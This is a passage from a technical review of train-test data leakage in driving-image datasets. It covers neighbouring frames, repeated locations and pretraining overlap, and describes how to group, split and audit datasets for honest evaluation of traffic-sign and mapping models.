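Zhao and colleagues kept each original image in TS-1M in the same split as its altered copies, but neither their paper nor its supplement mentions keeping images from the same track together.

TS-1M's sources include GTSRB and RTSD, both of which contain many images of the same sign. If Zhao and colleagues assigned these images to the training and test sets one by one, leakage is almost certain. The test set holds about 18% of the images, so a test image from the interior of a GTSRB track would have about a 97% chance of having an immediate neighbour in training. If an RTSD sign has seven images, each one in the test set would have a more than 99.99% chance of having at least one of the other six in training.

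This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues could have kept each source's original split. That seems unlikely, because they applied one ratio within every class, and GTSRB's final test set holds 24% of its images. Anyone with the released files could check by looking for GTSRB tracks that appear on both sides of the split, if the files kept their original names.

Any leakage would affect some of TS-1M's results more than others. The scores on rare classes and small crops come from the same test split as the overall score. A blurry 28-pixel crop is much easier to identify if the training set contains a 31-pixel crop of the same sign, so the scores may overstate how well the models read distant signs. The tests on held-out regions don't have this problem, because Zhao and colleagues removed the whole target dataset from training. For ResNet50, the 3.6-point gap between the two kinds of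 test could therefore come partly from leakage, as well as from the causes mentioned earlier.

### The Cirrus experiment

Babu and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding it deliberately. They used Cirrus, a Volvo Cars dataset of 6,285 images from seven sequences, each recorded in a different place in Silicon Valley. Five sequences formed the training set, and the other two, with 1,790 images, formed the test set. They copied test images into the training set in steps of 10% until it contained all of them, removing the same number of training images each time to keep its size constant. At each step they trained the detector YOLOv7, and they repeated each step ten times with different random choices. The table gives the average scores for some of the steps.

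| Test images copied into training | Number | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.553 | 0.469 | 0.486 |
| 10% | 179 | 0.622 | 0.563 | 0.595 |
| 30% | 537 | 0.761 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| 50% | 895 | 0.831 | 0.680 | 0.760 |
| 80% | 1,432 | 0.820 | 0.757 | 0.815 |
| 100% | 1,790 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.835 |

Copying just 179 images raised mAP by 0.109, or 22%, and copying all of them raised it by 72%. (The published mAP for 20% is 0.701, the same as for 30%. The percentage increases published with it imply 0.679, which is probably the right figure.)

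The experiment's main strength is that the test images never change, so the difference can only come from training. Training length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because training for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 100 changed the scores by less than 0.01.

The results depend on one detector and two test sequences. The starting score of 0.486 also reflects the move to new places, since each sequence comes from a different location. Babu and colleagues didn't control how many objects of each class were in the training set at each step, which could explain some of the smaller differences between steps.

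### Exact copies and neighbouring frames

Babu and colleagues copied the exact test images into the training set, whereas a random frame split puts only their neighbours there. Neighbouring frames may therefore inflate scores less than exact copies do, so 0.835 is better read as an extreme case than as the likely result of a careless split.

The intermediate scores give a rough idea of how much neighbours contribute. When half of the test images were in training, mAP was 0.760. If the copied half scored 0.835, as the whole set did when every image was copied, the other half must have scored about 0.685. That is 0.2 higher than without leakage, although the detector hadn't trained on any of those images. It had trained on neighbours of many of them, since with half the images copied at random, three-quarters of the rest would have a copied frame directly before or after them.

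This estimate is rough, because the mAP of a whole test set isn't the average of the mAPs of its two halves. Part of the gain may also come from learning the general look of the two sequences, such as their lighting and type of road, rather than from particular neighbouring frames. But a detector wouldn't have that advantage on a new drive either, so the gain would still make the test score too high.

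A second experiment is consistent with this. *D-LeDe* (2025), by Babu, Pandey and colleagues, repeats the procedure on KITTI, using the first 5,231 labelled images for training and the remaining 2,250 for testing. KITTI's image numbers evidently don't follow the order of recording, so splitting by number didn't keep neighbouring frames together and worked much like a random frame split. For example, training image 1453 and test image 5442 are almost identical.

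On KITTI, mAP rose only from 0.852 to 0.921 when every test image was in the training set, a gain of 0.069 compared with 0.349 on Cirrus. Babu and colleagues conclude that the original split already leaked, so exact copies could add little. Their paper, *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets*, found that near-identical frames affect 25% of KITTI's test images, which supports this conclusion. KITTI may also be easier, which would leave less room for improvement whether or not the split leaked.

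The same objection applies to the method Babu and colleagues propose for detecting leakage. They copy 10% and then 20% of the test images into training, and suspect leakage if the score rises by no more than 5% at each step. But a detector that already scores 0.96 can't improve by 5%, since the maximum is 1, so an easy test set would fail the check even without leakage. The 5% limit also comes from Cirrus alone, so a small rise is a reason to inspect the split but doesn't prove that it leaks.

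KITTI frames can be traced to the drive they came from, so a tester can avoid this leakage. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) evaluates laser-scanner detectors on 45 KITTI drives that supplied no training frames. It then compares splitting this evaluation data by frame with splitting it by recorded sequence. A third run splits by sequence but still counts each frame as a separate case. This separates the effect of having related frames on both sides of the split from the effect of overstating the amount of evidence, two errors that usually occur together.

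### Grouping frames when the drives are unknown

Some datasets no longer record which drive an image came from. Figueiredo and Mendes (2024), in *Analyzing Information Leakage on Video Object Detection Datasets*, conclude that random splitting leaks information when a dataset contains closely related frames from the same video. To prevent this, they describe each image as a list of numbers using CLIP, group images with similar descriptions, and assign whole groups at random to training, validation or test. They tested the splits with the YOLOv8 detector.

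Such groups match the original videos only approximately. Glazner, Tsfaty and colleagues (2025), in *Find the Leak, Fix the Split*, compared several ways of describing the images, with a score of 1 meaning that the groups matched the videos perfectly. On one collection of videos, CLIP scored 0.92 and the best method, DINO-V3, scored 0.96. On another, with one frame a second, CLIP scored 0.75 and DINO-V3 scored 0.87. A long drive can fall into several groups, for example when the car enters a tunnel, and the frames on either side of the boundary may end up in different sets. If the drive names are available, grouping by name is simpler and more reliable.

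Using image similarity to split a dataset can also make the split worse. *Exploring Image Similarity-Based Splitting Techniques in Automotive Perception Systems* (2024) considers using it to keep the training and test sets as alike as possible. It makes sense for an ordinary test set to have the same mix of weather and light as the training data. But the image most similar to a training frame is usually the next frame of the same video, so matching individual images would tend to put neighbouring frames on opposite sides of the split.

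Researchers widely recognise leakage, as Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, but few have measured its size on driving video. Glazner and colleagues, for instance, leave measuring how their grouping changes detector scores to future work.

A tester who suspects leakage in an existing benchmark can get a first estimate without training a model. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2026) split an aerial-image test set by whether each image had an exact duplicate in the training set. An existing model scored much higher on the duplicates. For driving video, the tester could split the test frames by whether their drive also supplied training frames. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so it would help to test both with a detector trained on another dataset, as a control.

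### How leakage changes the robustness drop

Leakage usually raises an ordinary test score, so the direction of the error is known. For a robustness drop it isn't, because leakage can raise the normal and hard scores by different amounts. These invented scores show what can happen to a detector whose true drop is 0.20:

| Situation | Normal score | Hard score | Drop | Drop as % of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
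| No leakage | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Only the normal images leak | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 47% |
| Both leak, the normal images more | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Both leak, the hard images more | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 15% |

The second row could easily occur in practice. For example, a tester might split a daytime dataset at random by frame and take the night images from a different dataset. The daytime test frames would then have neighbours in the training set and the night frames wouldn't, so darkness would seem to reduce the detector's performance more than it does. The third row shows that a percentage can be correct even when both scores are wrong.

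With synthetic corruptions, the clean and corrupted scores come from the same frames, and it is harder to predict whether leakage makes the drop between them look too large or too small. If the detector has memorised fine details, such as the texture of a wall, blur or noise will remove them, so leakage raises the clean score more and the drop looks too large. If it has memorised large shapes, such as a bridge or a row of houses, these may still be visible in moderate fog when a small sign no longer is. The detector can then put a box where the sign stood in the neighbouring training frame, and the drop looks too small. Leakage also tends to shrink the drop when the clean score would be close to its maximum anyway, because only the corrupted score has much room to rise.

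Leakage could also change which of two detectors looks more robust. A larger network can usually memorise more, so it may gain more from a leaky split than a smaller one. If most of that gain is on corrupted images, a tester might choose the larger network for robustness it doesn't have on new roads.

No published study seems to have measured how frame leakage changes a robustness drop. The Cirrus and KITTI experiments included no corrupted images, and Babu and colleagues didn't report separate scores for difficult conditions.

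The Cirrus experiment would be easy to extend. The tester would keep the two test sequences fixed and set aside every second frame in them for testing. One detector would train only on the other five sequences. For a second detector, the unused frames of the test sequences would replace some of those training images, so it would train on neighbours of the test images but never on the test images themselves. Both detectors would then run on the same test frames, clean and with fog, blur and noise at several severities. The difference between their drops in performance would show how much leakage distorts the result for each corruption. Repeating this with a small and a large network would show whether leakage also changes their ranking.

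## How places driven more than once leak into the test set

Putting all the frames from a drive into either the training set or the test set stops neighbouring frames from being split between them, but two drives can still pass the same junction. Suppose a car passes a stop sign on a sunny Monday and again on a foggy Thursday, and the Monday drive goes into the training set and the Thursday drive into the test set. The traffic, light and weather have changed, so no test frame has a near-duplicate in training. But the sign, its pole and the church behind it haven't moved, so a detector that memorised them from Monday's images still has an advantage on Thursday's.

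Networks can learn to classify objects from their surroundings. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), classifiers trained only on image backgrounds were about 40% to 50% accurate, compared with 11% by chance. Those backgrounds were typical of a kind of object, as water is of fish, so the result doesn't show how well a network remembers a particular street corner.

Leakage is especially likely in robustness test sets, because a good way to isolate the effect of weather is to film the same streets in good and bad conditions, as ACDC does. If a tester trains a detector on ACDC's clear images and tests it on the foggy ones, most of the signs in the test will also appear in the training images, so the clear images are a useful control only if they stay out of the training set.

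### Overlap in nuScenes and Argoverse 2

Much of the evidence comes from online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from current sensor readings, without a stored map. Like signs, these features stay in place. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), Lilja, Fu and colleagues counted how many validation and test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. They then split each dataset geographically, using separate neighbourhoods of the same cities for training, validation and testing.

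| Dataset | Split | Validation samples within 5 m of training | Test samples within 5 m of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | original | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| nuScenes | geographic | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | original | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Argoverse 2 | geographic | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both original splits keep each drive whole, so this overlap comes entirely from cars returning to the same streets. *StreamMapNet* (2023) also mapped the overlap and proposed a split to reduce it. *MapLightning* (2026) still finds 2.1% overlap in StreamMapNet's nuScenes split by the 5-metre measure, and uses the split by Lilja and colleagues instead.

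For signs, a 5-metre limit probably misses some overlap. *Review. Machine learning techniques for traffic sign detection* (2017) describes a Belgian dataset that includes signs up to 50 metres from the camera, so two cars 40 metres apart could easily photograph the same one. For a similar reason, *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (2024) leaves a 55-metre gap around its test areas. But distance alone ignores direction, and a car going the other way photographs only the back of the sign.

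On nuScenes, the mapping model MapTRv2 scored an mAP of 61.5 on the original validation set and 26.7 with the geographic split. (This mAP counts a predicted line as correct if it lies close enough to the true one, instead of using IoU.) Across the models that draw maps as lines, mAP fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2.

The two splits have different test images, so the new neighbourhoods could be harder, but other results from Lilja and colleagues suggest that memorisation is the main cause. One model trained on the original split drew a side road that none of the cameras could see. It used only the current images, so it couldn't have taken the road from earlier images in the same drive.

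They also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. The extra frames show the same streets from slightly different positions, which helps a model map streets in its training data but does little to help it map new ones.

MapTRv2's average score was 21.4 when its training and test data came from different parts of nuScenes altogether, such as Boston and a district of Singapore. Most of the loss had already happened with the move to other neighbourhoods. If the unfamiliar look of the test streets were the main problem, this larger move should have lowered the score much further.

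In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the original nuScenes validation set and grouped the results by overlap with the training area. The model, which also receives an aerial photograph of the car's surroundings, scored 87.2 where the overlap was at least 80%, 62.8 where it was partial, and 54.0 where it was at most 20%. Differences in training can't explain the pattern, because all three scores come from the same model. But the three groups show different streets, and the last has only 283 of the 6,019 samples. The gap would probably be smaller for a camera-only model, because the aerial photograph of a place is identical in training and testing.

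### Testing both models on the same scenes

A stronger design is to train two models on different splits and test both on the same scenes. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) does this on NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. Each model plans the next four seconds, and a simulation scores the plan from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, compared with 0.2% in the geographic split the paper introduces.

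They trained each model separately on the original training set and the geographic one, and repeated this with three random seeds for two of the models. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while LTF and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP has no sensors for its surroundings and plans from the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place. The table shows how many points each model lost by training on the geographic split. A minus sign means it gained.

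| Model | Each version on its own test set | Both on the same 7,941 scenes | Same scenes, with an earlier training drive | Same scenes, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 2.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | −2.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The overlap appears almost harmless in the first column, particularly for LTF, probably because the geographic test set is easier and hides part of the other models' loss. Ego-MLP gained 2.3 points there, although that model can't benefit from new or familiar surroundings.

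The second column removes this problem, because both versions of a model are tested on the same scenes and neither trained on any of them. The main difference is that the original version may have trained on other drives past the same places. The training sets also differ in their mix of cities: Singapore makes up 6.1% of the original set and 9.4% of the geographic one. Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much such differences matter, though they could matter more for a model that uses cameras.

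The last two columns divide the 7,941 scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. If the original training set were simply better, models trained on it should do better in both groups. Training on it gave DiffusionDrive and DrivoR a clear advantage only at the 6,769 scenes that such a drive had passed. At the other 1,172, LTF did better after training on the geographic split, but this result came from about ten drives in Singapore.

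Most of the scenes without a training drive are in Singapore, so a difference between cities could have produced the pattern. Poh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each city. In Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, all three models with sensors had a larger advantage at places with a training drive, although DrivoR's result in Boston could be due to chance. Las Vegas had too few scenes without a training drive to tell.

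DiffusionDrive's results also allow a rough comparison between memorizing a place and memorizing a test image. The original version led by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by 6.9 points at places that were in its training data only from other drives. For this model, then, keeping test drives out of training removed hardly any of the advantage as long as other drives passed the same places.

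DiffusionDrive's predicted maps show that it had memorised places. Its cameras can't see about 65% of the area it maps, yet after training on the original split, its map of the road was almost as accurate in the hidden parts (IoU 0.65) as in the visible ones (0.66). After training on the geographic split, the IoU was 0.48 in the hidden parts and 0.54 in the visible ones. Poh and colleagues then removed map drawing from the training of DiffusionDrive and LTF, but the difference in driving score remained. A model can therefore memorise places without any training on maps, which makes it more plausible that a detector trained only on boxes does so too.

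### Cars and pedestrians move, but their surroundings don't

Place leakage should help a model less with detecting cars and pedestrians than with detecting road edges. Lilja and colleagues consider the original nuScenes split fair for object detection, because keeping drives whole prevents the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both training and testing. But a detector may still memorize where cars usually park or how a road slopes, which helps it estimate how far away objects are.

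Poh and colleagues trained one version of SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path, on each of the two nuScenes splits. Its detection mAP was 0.418 on the original split and 0.328 on the geographic one, a fall of 22%. Its mapping score fell by 59%. The larger fall in mapping fits the idea that fixed features are easier to memorise. However, the two versions were tested on different scenes, so memorisation may not explain all of the fall in detection. The geographic split's test scenes could contain more distant or hidden objects, for example. Testing both versions on nuScenes scenes that neither was trained on would give a better estimate of the effect of memorisation.

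Objects can also differ between places. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) reports that a laser-based detector trained on KITTI did 36% worse on Waymo than one trained on Waymo, largely because cars in KITTI tend to be smaller. A detector can therefore do worse abroad without having memorised any street. Vehicle size should matter much less within one city.

An older experiment on KITTI kept the test images the same. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, studied systems that find cars in 3D from one image, first using a separate network to estimate the distance of every pixel. The researchers found that the distance network's usual training set contained 1,226 of the 3,769 images in the detector's validation set. They retrained the network on images taken at least 200 metres from any detector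 training or validation image.

With the new distance network, the detector PatchNet's AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell from 18.2 to 10.6 on the validation set, but only from 8.7 to 7.4 on the official test set. If the new network were just worse at judging distance, the two scores should have fallen by similar amounts, so most of the validation drop probably came from removing the overlap between the old network's training images and the validation set. The drop doesn't measure place leakage alone, because the old training set contained exact copies as well as other images from the same streets. But it shows that a detector with a clean split of its own can still receive leaked information from a network trained earlier.

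### Opposing evidence from Pittsburgh

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) conclude that memorised places are unlikely to be the main explanation for high driving scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, a harder version of the NAVSIM benchmark, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test on Bench2Drive, which uses simulated towns, removing two towns from training changed the score in those towns from 61.0 to 61.2.

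Part of the NAVSIMv2 test uses re-rendered scenes, for which software builds a 3D model from recorded images and draws the view from a position the car never occupied. Poh and colleagues point out that their tests use recorded scenes, where memorizing earlier drives may help a model more. They repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with recorded NAVSIMv1 scenes. Without Pittsburgh in training, DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded part of the NAVSIMv2 test, DiffusionDrive lost 19 points and LTF lost 16.

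This is a good reply for recorded footage, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the Pittsburgh test with DrivoR, the model Löwens and colleagues used, or test any model on the re-rendered scenes. Leaving out a whole city also removes general experience of its roads, so the 11 points aren't all due to remembered places. The two groups may not have removed the same drives, since Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the training data and Poh and colleagues kept 91%.

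A rise of 3.7 points after removing relevant training data could also be chance. The recorded part of the NAVSIMv2 test has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes from 19 drives, and Poh and colleagues' 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss on them is 12 to 29 points. Poh and colleagues' results are more relevant to test sets cut from recorded drives, and the same-scene comparison on the geographic split is stronger evidence than either Pittsburgh experiment.

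### No direct measurement for traffic signs

No published study seems to have measured how much place leakage raises a traffic-sign detector's score. The mapping results can't simply be applied to signs, because a mapping model has to draw road it can't see, whereas a sign is usually in plain view. Place memory probably helps a sign detector most when the sign is faint or partly hidden, and a robustness test set is supposed to measure how well the detector handles those cases.

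Suppose a test set has 100 signs, each photographed by day and at night, and 80 of them are in places that were also driven by day for the training set. In new places, the detector finds 95% of signs by day and 60% at night. In familiar places, it also finds a quarter of the signs it would otherwise miss, because it has memorized them from training. By day, it would have missed 4 of the 80 familiar signs and now finds 1 of them, so recall on the full test set rises to 96%. At night, it would have missed 32 and now finds 8 of them, so recall rises to 68%. The measured drop in recall from day to night is therefore 28 points instead of 35, which makes the detector look more robust than it would be on new streets.

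Some sign datasets partly prevent this leakage. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) presents a Slovenian dataset with 6,957 images and 200 classes. Its designers split the images at random but kept all images of the same physical sign on one side of the split, so no test sign appears in training. The surroundings can still leak, because a training image of one sign may show the buildings around the next one. For the Mapillary set, Ertler and colleagues matched the three splits by class and by attributes such as ambiguity, which doesn't stop the same place from appearing in more than one split. Zhao and colleagues' TS-1M tests on held-out regions do separate places, but they use cropped images, which show little of the surroundings.

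The same-scene comparison would work well for signs. A tester would choose signs that appear in two drives on different days, then train one detector on the first drive and another on the same number of images of similar signs elsewhere. Testing both on the second drive, by day and at night, would show how much familiarity with the place affects the robustness drop.

The tester could also erase the signs from the test images. If the first detector still drew boxes where the signs had been and the second didn't, the first would be relying on the surroundings.

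### When a geographic split is the wrong test

A geographic split measures how well a detector works in places that aren't in its training data. Testers don't always need to know this, and Lilja and colleagues stress that the test regions should reflect the intended use.

| Intended use | Suitable test images |
|---|---|
| Shuttle on a fixed route | later days on the same route |
| Taxi service throughout one city | streets in that city that are absent from training |
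| Car sold in several countries | cities and countries that are absent from training |

A shuttle that drives the same six-kilometre loop will pass the same signs every day. Its operator needs to know whether the detector will find them next month, in rain or after dark. A detector that works well on the loop could fail a test set from another part of town. It would be better to train on earlier days and test on later ones, without splitting any day between the two. The training and test sets would then share locations, but this isn't leakage because the shuttle will keep driving the same loop.

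Some developers deliberately give a model knowledge of the places it will drive through. *PriorEye*, for example, supplies a planning model with earlier street-level images of its route. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's current camera images with stored information from earlier drives nearby. DrivoR then scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information. Knowledge of a place can be very useful, so a high score on familiar roads doesn't show that a model is responding to what is in front of it.

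This matters even on a fixed route, because signs change. In one scene, Poh and colleagues found that models trained on the original split reproduced the map labels of a place in their training data even where the cameras showed something else. A sign detector that did the same might report a speed limit that roadworks had replaced. The shuttle's test set should therefore include places where signs have been added, removed or changed since the training drives, with a separate score for those places.

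## Splitting the data, checking the split and counting independent cases

A split prevents leakage only if related frames stay together, whether they come from the same track, the same drive or the same place. A program can arrange this in five steps:

1. Link frames. Two frames get a link if they belong to the same track or drive, or if they show the same place.
2. Form groups. Frames belong to one group if a chain of links connects them, even if they have no direct link.
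3. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test. Start with the groups that contain the rarest classes, and put each group in the set that is furthest below its target. Count physical signs, not images.
4. Leave a buffer. Where two sets meet on the map, discard the frames near the border.
5. Keep copies with their source. Every flipped, recoloured or artificially foggy version of an image goes into the same set as the original. The easiest way to ensure this is to split the data before making any copies.

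### A worked example with twelve drives

Suppose a test car has recorded twelve short drives in one town, with 100 labelled frames each. The rare class is the level-crossing sign, and the drives pass only six of these signs. The tester wants the test set to contain a quarter of the drives and two of the six signs.

| Drives in the group | Reason for the link | Level-crossing signs |
|---|---|---|
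| 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2 cross the same bridge, 2 and 3 pass the same school | 3 |
| 4, 5 | same roundabout | 0 |
| 6, 7 | same street by day and at night | 1 |
| 8 | none | 1 |
| 9 | none | 1 |
| 10 | none | 0 |
| 11 | none | 0 |
| 12 | none | 0 |

Drives 1 and 3 have no place in common, but each shares a place with drive 2. If drive 1 and drive 3 were in different sets, one in training and one in test, drive 2 would share a place with the opposite set whichever one it joined, so all three must stay together.

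There are 220 ways to choose three of the twelve drives, and only 21 of them keep every group whole. A random split by drive would therefore put the same place on both sides about 90% of the time. Five of those 21 choices include two level-crossing signs. Drives 6, 7 and 8 are the best of these for a robustness test, because they show one of the signs both by day and at night.

If drives 9 and 10 become the validation set, the seven drives left for training contain three level-crossing signs, all from the first group. A different split could change which sets these signs are in, but getting more of them would require more recording.

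With thousands of groups, a program can't try every combination. It can assign the groups one at a time, as in step 3, then swap pairs of groups as long as this improves the balance.

### When the groups become too large

If a fleet drives around one city for long enough, chains of shared places can join nearly all its drives into a single group, which leaves nothing to split. Chains of similar images can cause the same problem. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of computer-hardware photographs in which chaining merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into one group.

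They switched to a method that doesn't chain images together. A program picks one image as a centre, groups it with every remaining image that is similar enough to it, and then repeats this with a new centre. But two similar images can land in different groups if only one of them is close enough to the centre, so some near-duplicates may still end up on opposite sides of the split. Chaining is the right choice for frames of one track, because they belong together even if the sign looks very different at 60 metres and at 5 metres.

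The usual way to keep a place from appearing in more than one set is to divide the map into regions and assign each region to one set. Poh and colleagues did this for NAVSIMv1, where discarding every overlapping test scene would have left very few. In their nuScenes split, they also cut in two any scene that crossed a border. Assigning whole regions makes the sets hard to balance, though. Las Vegas, for example, makes up 33.5% of the original NAVSIMv1 test set and 55.6% of the new one. The few remaining overlaps are at the borders between regions, and a buffer there would have removed them.

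The width of the buffer depends on how far away a sign is still recognisable in the image. If that distance is 60 metres, two cameras facing the same way can record the same sign only when they are no more than 60 metres apart, so a 60-metre gap is enough for signs. Two cameras facing each other can record the same building from up to 120 metres apart, so the gap must be 120 metres to separate the backgrounds as well.

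A 120-metre buffer covers about half as much ground as the test area it surrounds if that area is a one-kilometre square, and almost three times as much if it is a 250-metre square. A few large regions therefore waste less footage than many small ones, but they make it harder to balance the classes.

A narrower gap may be enough for some tasks. In the NAVSIMv1 comparison, the advantage from familiar places was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. That result is for path planning, so it may not apply to signs that a camera records from much further away.

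### Finding near-duplicates with a perceptual hash

After splitting the data, the tester should look for related images that the links missed, for example because a drive has the wrong name. A perceptual hash can help find them. It turns an image into a short code, often of 64 bits, that hardly changes when the image changes slightly. A common method shrinks the image to a small grey picture, measures its coarse patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for each below. The number of bits that differ between two codes measures how different the images are. The eight-bit codes 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two bits, while the 64-bit codes of two unrelated images differ in about 32 bits.

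Babu and colleagues treat images as similar if their codes differ in at most 10 bits. They compared every training image with every test image in their KITTI and Cirrus splits:

| Bits that differ | KITTI pairs | Cirrus pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 851 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,662 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,141 | 2 |
| 6 | 6,047 | 3 |
| 8 | 5,417 | 15 |
| 10 | 6,251 | 27 |
| Total | 27,369 | 47 |

Cirrus is a useful control because its training and test sequences come from different places, so its 47 matches, out of about 8 million pairs, are probably false. The KITTI split has about 12 million pairs and nearly 600 times as many matches, so most of those must be real. The choice of limit still matters, since a limit of 10 bits gives six times as many KITTI matches as a limit of 2. A good way to choose the limit is to look at some pairs from each row of the table.

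### The audit of six driving datasets

In 2026, Babu and four colleagues used hashes and embeddings to check the default splits of six datasets for almost identical images. They found 4,513 pairs in KITTI, affecting 25% of its test images, and 562 in ZOD, affecting 5%. BDD100K, ONCE, Cirrus and SODA10M had at most three pairs each.

The KITTI result probably doesn't apply to the official test set. The figure of 4,513 exactly matches the number of pairs in the table above that differ in 0 or 2 bits. That table comes from the split by file number in Babu and colleagues' KITTI experiment, so the audit's "default" split is probably the same one. If so, about 560 test images have near-copies in training, with an average of eight each. The audit is then good evidence against splitting KITTI's labelled images by file number, but it provides little evidence about scores from the official server.

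ZOD's 5% is more surprising, because the dataset has only one labelled frame per recording. Some pairs may come from two recordings made moments apart on the same road. Others could be false matches between empty motorways or dark scenes, which have similar patterns of light and dark.

Training and test drives in the other four datasets may still cover the same places, despite the near-zero results. When a car passes the same stop sign on two different days, changes in lane, traffic and shadows can make the two images' hashes differ as much as those of unrelated images. For example, a hash check would probably find few near-duplicates in the original nuScenes split, although most of its test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

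The hardware photographs provide similar evidence. When Lobandi and colleagues removed training images that came from the same web page as a test image but weren't near-duplicates of it, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Part of that loss may come from having fewer training images, but the result suggests that records of an image's source can reveal links that a hash misses. For driving data, the equivalent check is to plot the GPS positions of the training and test frames on one map.

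### Finding looser matches with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained network produces to describe an image. Images with similar content tend to have similar lists, even when their pixels differ. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, used CLIP embeddings and counted two images as near-identical if their similarity was at least 0.95. They tested this threshold by searching a photo collection for the originals of images they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered. It produced almost no false matches but caught only 16% of the altered copies. For a driving dataset, it would be safer to list the few most similar training images for each test image, whatever their similarity, and have a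 person inspect a sample.

The best network depends on what has changed between the images. In the same test, DINOv2 handled altered colours best, while CLIP did better with cropping. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was best at grouping frames by source video in a comparison by Glazner and colleagues. That comparison included no driving datasets or detector scores. DINOv3 also led on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, scoring 0.80 on the harder collection, compared with 0.66 for CLIP and 0.38 for SIFT, an older method that doesn't use a neural network.

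### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the share of test images that have a group-mate in the training set:

L = (test images whose group also contains a training image) / (all test images)

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) counts leaked images in the same way, after chaining near-duplicates into groups. A split that keeps every group whole has a leakage rate of 0. Lobandi and colleagues give a rate of 0.75 for a random split of the individual hardware photographs.

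The leakage rate depends on what counts as a group. Suppose the tester in the earlier example had chosen drives 2, 6 and 10 for the test set. The rate is 0 if each drive is its own group, but 200/300, or 67%, if drives that share a place are also grouped together, because drives 2 and 6 then have group-mates in training. Anyone who reports a leakage rate should therefore say which links they used to form groups.

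A high leakage rate doesn't always raise the score much. Lobandi and colleagues put near-duplicates of test images back into training, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 0.37. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when scored against human labels, and by 3.0 points against labels from a model. The training labels also came from a model, so a memorised copy gave that model's label, whether or not it was correct. In the Cirrus experiment, by contrast, copying a tenth of the test images into training raised mAP by 0.109.

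Repairing a bad split afterwards can mean discarding much of the training data. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) took a frame every four to ten seconds from videos of pipes, split the frames 70/15/15, and then used a hash to remove training images that resembled test images. This cut the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922. Grouping the frames by video before splitting could have saved most of those images, and would also have kept views of the same pipe on one side of the split even when the hash didn't match them.

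### Leaks that splitting cannot stop

Most detectors start from a network that has already been trained on millions of other images, a stage called pretraining. If those images include the test images, even a perfect split of the driving data doesn't keep the test images out of training. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, for five well-known benchmarks and found between 1.8% and 10.7% of each benchmark's test images.

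They then tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 images with a near-identical copy in LAION, and 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. The images with near-identical copies make up less than 5% of the ImageNet validation set, so a gain of this size would raise the overall score by only about 0.6 points. Images with many copies on the web may also be easier to recognise. Testing the same images with a model that wasn't trained on LAION would show how much of the gap comes from leakage.

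Leakage can even lower a score. Ramos and colleagues also found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the training set, but 778 of them had a different label there. ResNet50 scored 29% on those 778 and 100% on the other 11, presumably because it had memorised the training labels. An unremarkable score therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

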